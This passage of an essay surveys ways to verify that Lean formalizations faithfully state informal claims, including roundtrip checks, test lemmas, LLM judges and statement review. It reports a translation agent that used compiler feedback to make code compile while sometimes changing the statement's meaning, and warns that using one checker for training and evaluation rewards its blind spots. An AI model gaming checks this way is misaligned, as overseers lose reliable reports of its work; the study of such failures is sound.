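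*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step, translating the English description back into formal language and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they aren't, some translation went wrong. Equivalence is weaker evidence that the original translation was faithful, because if it drops a condition and the later translations are accurate, both formal versions will lack that condition.

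### Test lemmas and searches for counterexamples

A *test lemma* is a simple fact that should be provable if a definition is right. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, imagines a library in which "IsPrime" means "prime and greater than 3". Lean would accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6, and a reader might think this is true of all primes. Trying to prove that 2 is prime would expose the problem. For fairness, a test lemma might be that two equally qualified applicants always have the same chance of acceptance, and the rule that picks women at random is a counterexample.

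Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) used a much larger test in *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*. They formalized a very general theorem with complicated definitions, then used it to prove Lennart Carleson's 1966 theorem on when Fourier series converge. The statement of Carleson's theorem is easy to check because it needs only one definition that isn't already in mathlib. If the general statement had been too weak, this second proof would probably have failed. Test lemmas are therefore a useful complement to the main proof, which gives almost no protection against a statement that is too weak. Their accuracy depends on which lemmas someone thinks to try, so there is no general figure for it.

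Language models can also search for cases that would expose a mistake. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start with an English claim and alter it in a known way, for instance by dropping a condition. They ask a model for statements that follow from one version but not the other, and use Lean to test how the formal candidate relates to each statement. On their own collection of 2,183 pairs, this method caught 89.6% of the mistranslations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful translations. A plain language-model judge caught 63.3% of the mistranslations. A single test statement exposed an error between 31% and 62% of the time, depending on the type of error. The method can't detect a wrong choice of convention if that choice makes no difference to what Lean can prove.

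Amster and colleagues explain that AlphaVerus, the program-translation system described earlier, has a model try to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as one that always returns an empty list. This is probably the easiest of these methods to adapt to a concept like low impact, because it needs no reference translation. Someone would still have to decide whether each solution it found was a failure.

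### Shared blind spots and gaming

A checker that learned from the same texts as the writer may overlook the same things. Suppose the writer is a system that leaves an important case out of 10% of its definitions. A checker that misses a fifth of these omissions lets 2% of the definitions through with a gap. One that shares the writer's assumptions and misses four fifths lets 8% through.

Zhang and colleagues describe a mistake that both a model and a person made. The English statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. In mathlib, the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse is zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean version's conditions without containing the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of the three human reviewers. GPT-5.2 gave it 6, so using two models helped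 here. But Gemini also accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this agreement isn't independent confirmation. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) tries to prevent such mistakes by giving the judge the library's definitions and telling it not to rely on what a name suggests.

Judges can also fall behind the systems they evaluate. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only four as translation errors, although Opus was partly reviewing its own work. The share is low partly because accurate systems make few errors for a judge to catch. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and catches 90% of bad ones, 79% of its rejections are correct for a system that is wrong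 30% of the time, but only 8% are correct for one that is wrong 1% of the time.

The more serious problem is using the same checker to train a system and to evaluate it. *MathForm* (2026) used one checking prompt to filter the training data, reward the system and evaluate it. A type of error the prompt misses would earn a reward in training and then pass the final evaluation.

Even a reliable checker can have this effect if it measures something other than faithfulness. When Zhang and colleagues let their translation agent see Lean's error messages and try again, the share of statements that compiled rose by an average of 49 percentage points. The two judges rejected the translations that accounted for 22 of those points. The agent used the messages to get its code to compile, and sometimes changed the meaning of the statement in doing so.

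Developers can reduce this risk by keeping one checker out of training and having people examine a random sample of the statements it *accepts*, since examining only rejections would miss any unfaithful statements that passed. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), a hand audit of 50 translated steps that had passed an automatic logic check found 46 faithful, three too strong and one with a changed meaning. None was too weak, which is slight evidence that selection for weak statements is more severe in some settings than in others.

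### Reporting the gap and reviewing the statement

Authors can make all of these checks easier by stating, next to the theorem, where the definition and the concept differ. For the apprenticeships, the note might read: "This rule accepts men and women at equal rates. The theorem does not cover how the rule chooses within each group, how it treats other groups, or what accepted applicants receive." Calling the formal property "equal acceptance" instead of "fairness" also helps, because people often quote a theorem's name without its definitions.

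Guu writes such a note about a Lean theorem on moonshine, a link between number theory and a huge symmetry group called the Monster. The theorem establishes that suitable groups exist. Guu explains in a footnote that the theorem does not identify them with the groups John Conway and Simon Norton had specified, and that one step connecting the theorem to the usual geometric definition is proved only on paper. Without these few lines, a reader would need days to work this out from the code.

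Authors could list the definitions they tried and abandoned, with the step of the proof that failed for each, so that readers can see how the definition drifted from the original concept. A note about the final definition alone wouldn't show this. A researcher would need half a page for the list, and an AI system could produce it with almost no effort.

Journals and conferences could also review statements separately from proofs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) does this with AI judges, one of which sees the theorem but not the proof, and another the proof but not the theorem. A conference could ask one human reviewer to read the informal claim, the definitions and the theorem, and submit a report before seeing anything else.

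Becker and colleagues made this practical for a large project by putting the main theorems, and every definition they need that isn't already in mathlib, into one file. The file has 170 lines, while the whole project has about 35,600. They also used a program to check that the theorems proved elsewhere match those in the file, so a reviewer can ignore the rest. For an alignment paper, the file might be a single page, and the reviewer would spend most of the time thinking of cases.

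Someone has to repeat the review when the definitions change. Guu's theorem depends on two large libraries that used different versions of Lean and represented a key algebra in different ways. Connecting them required moving one to newer software and proving that the two versions of the algebra matched. Lean can confirm that the code still compiles after such a change, but not that the words still mean what the earlier reviewer thought. Guu therefore expects a shortage of trusted maintainers, not of provers. A published review of a statement should at least record which version of each definition the reviewer read.
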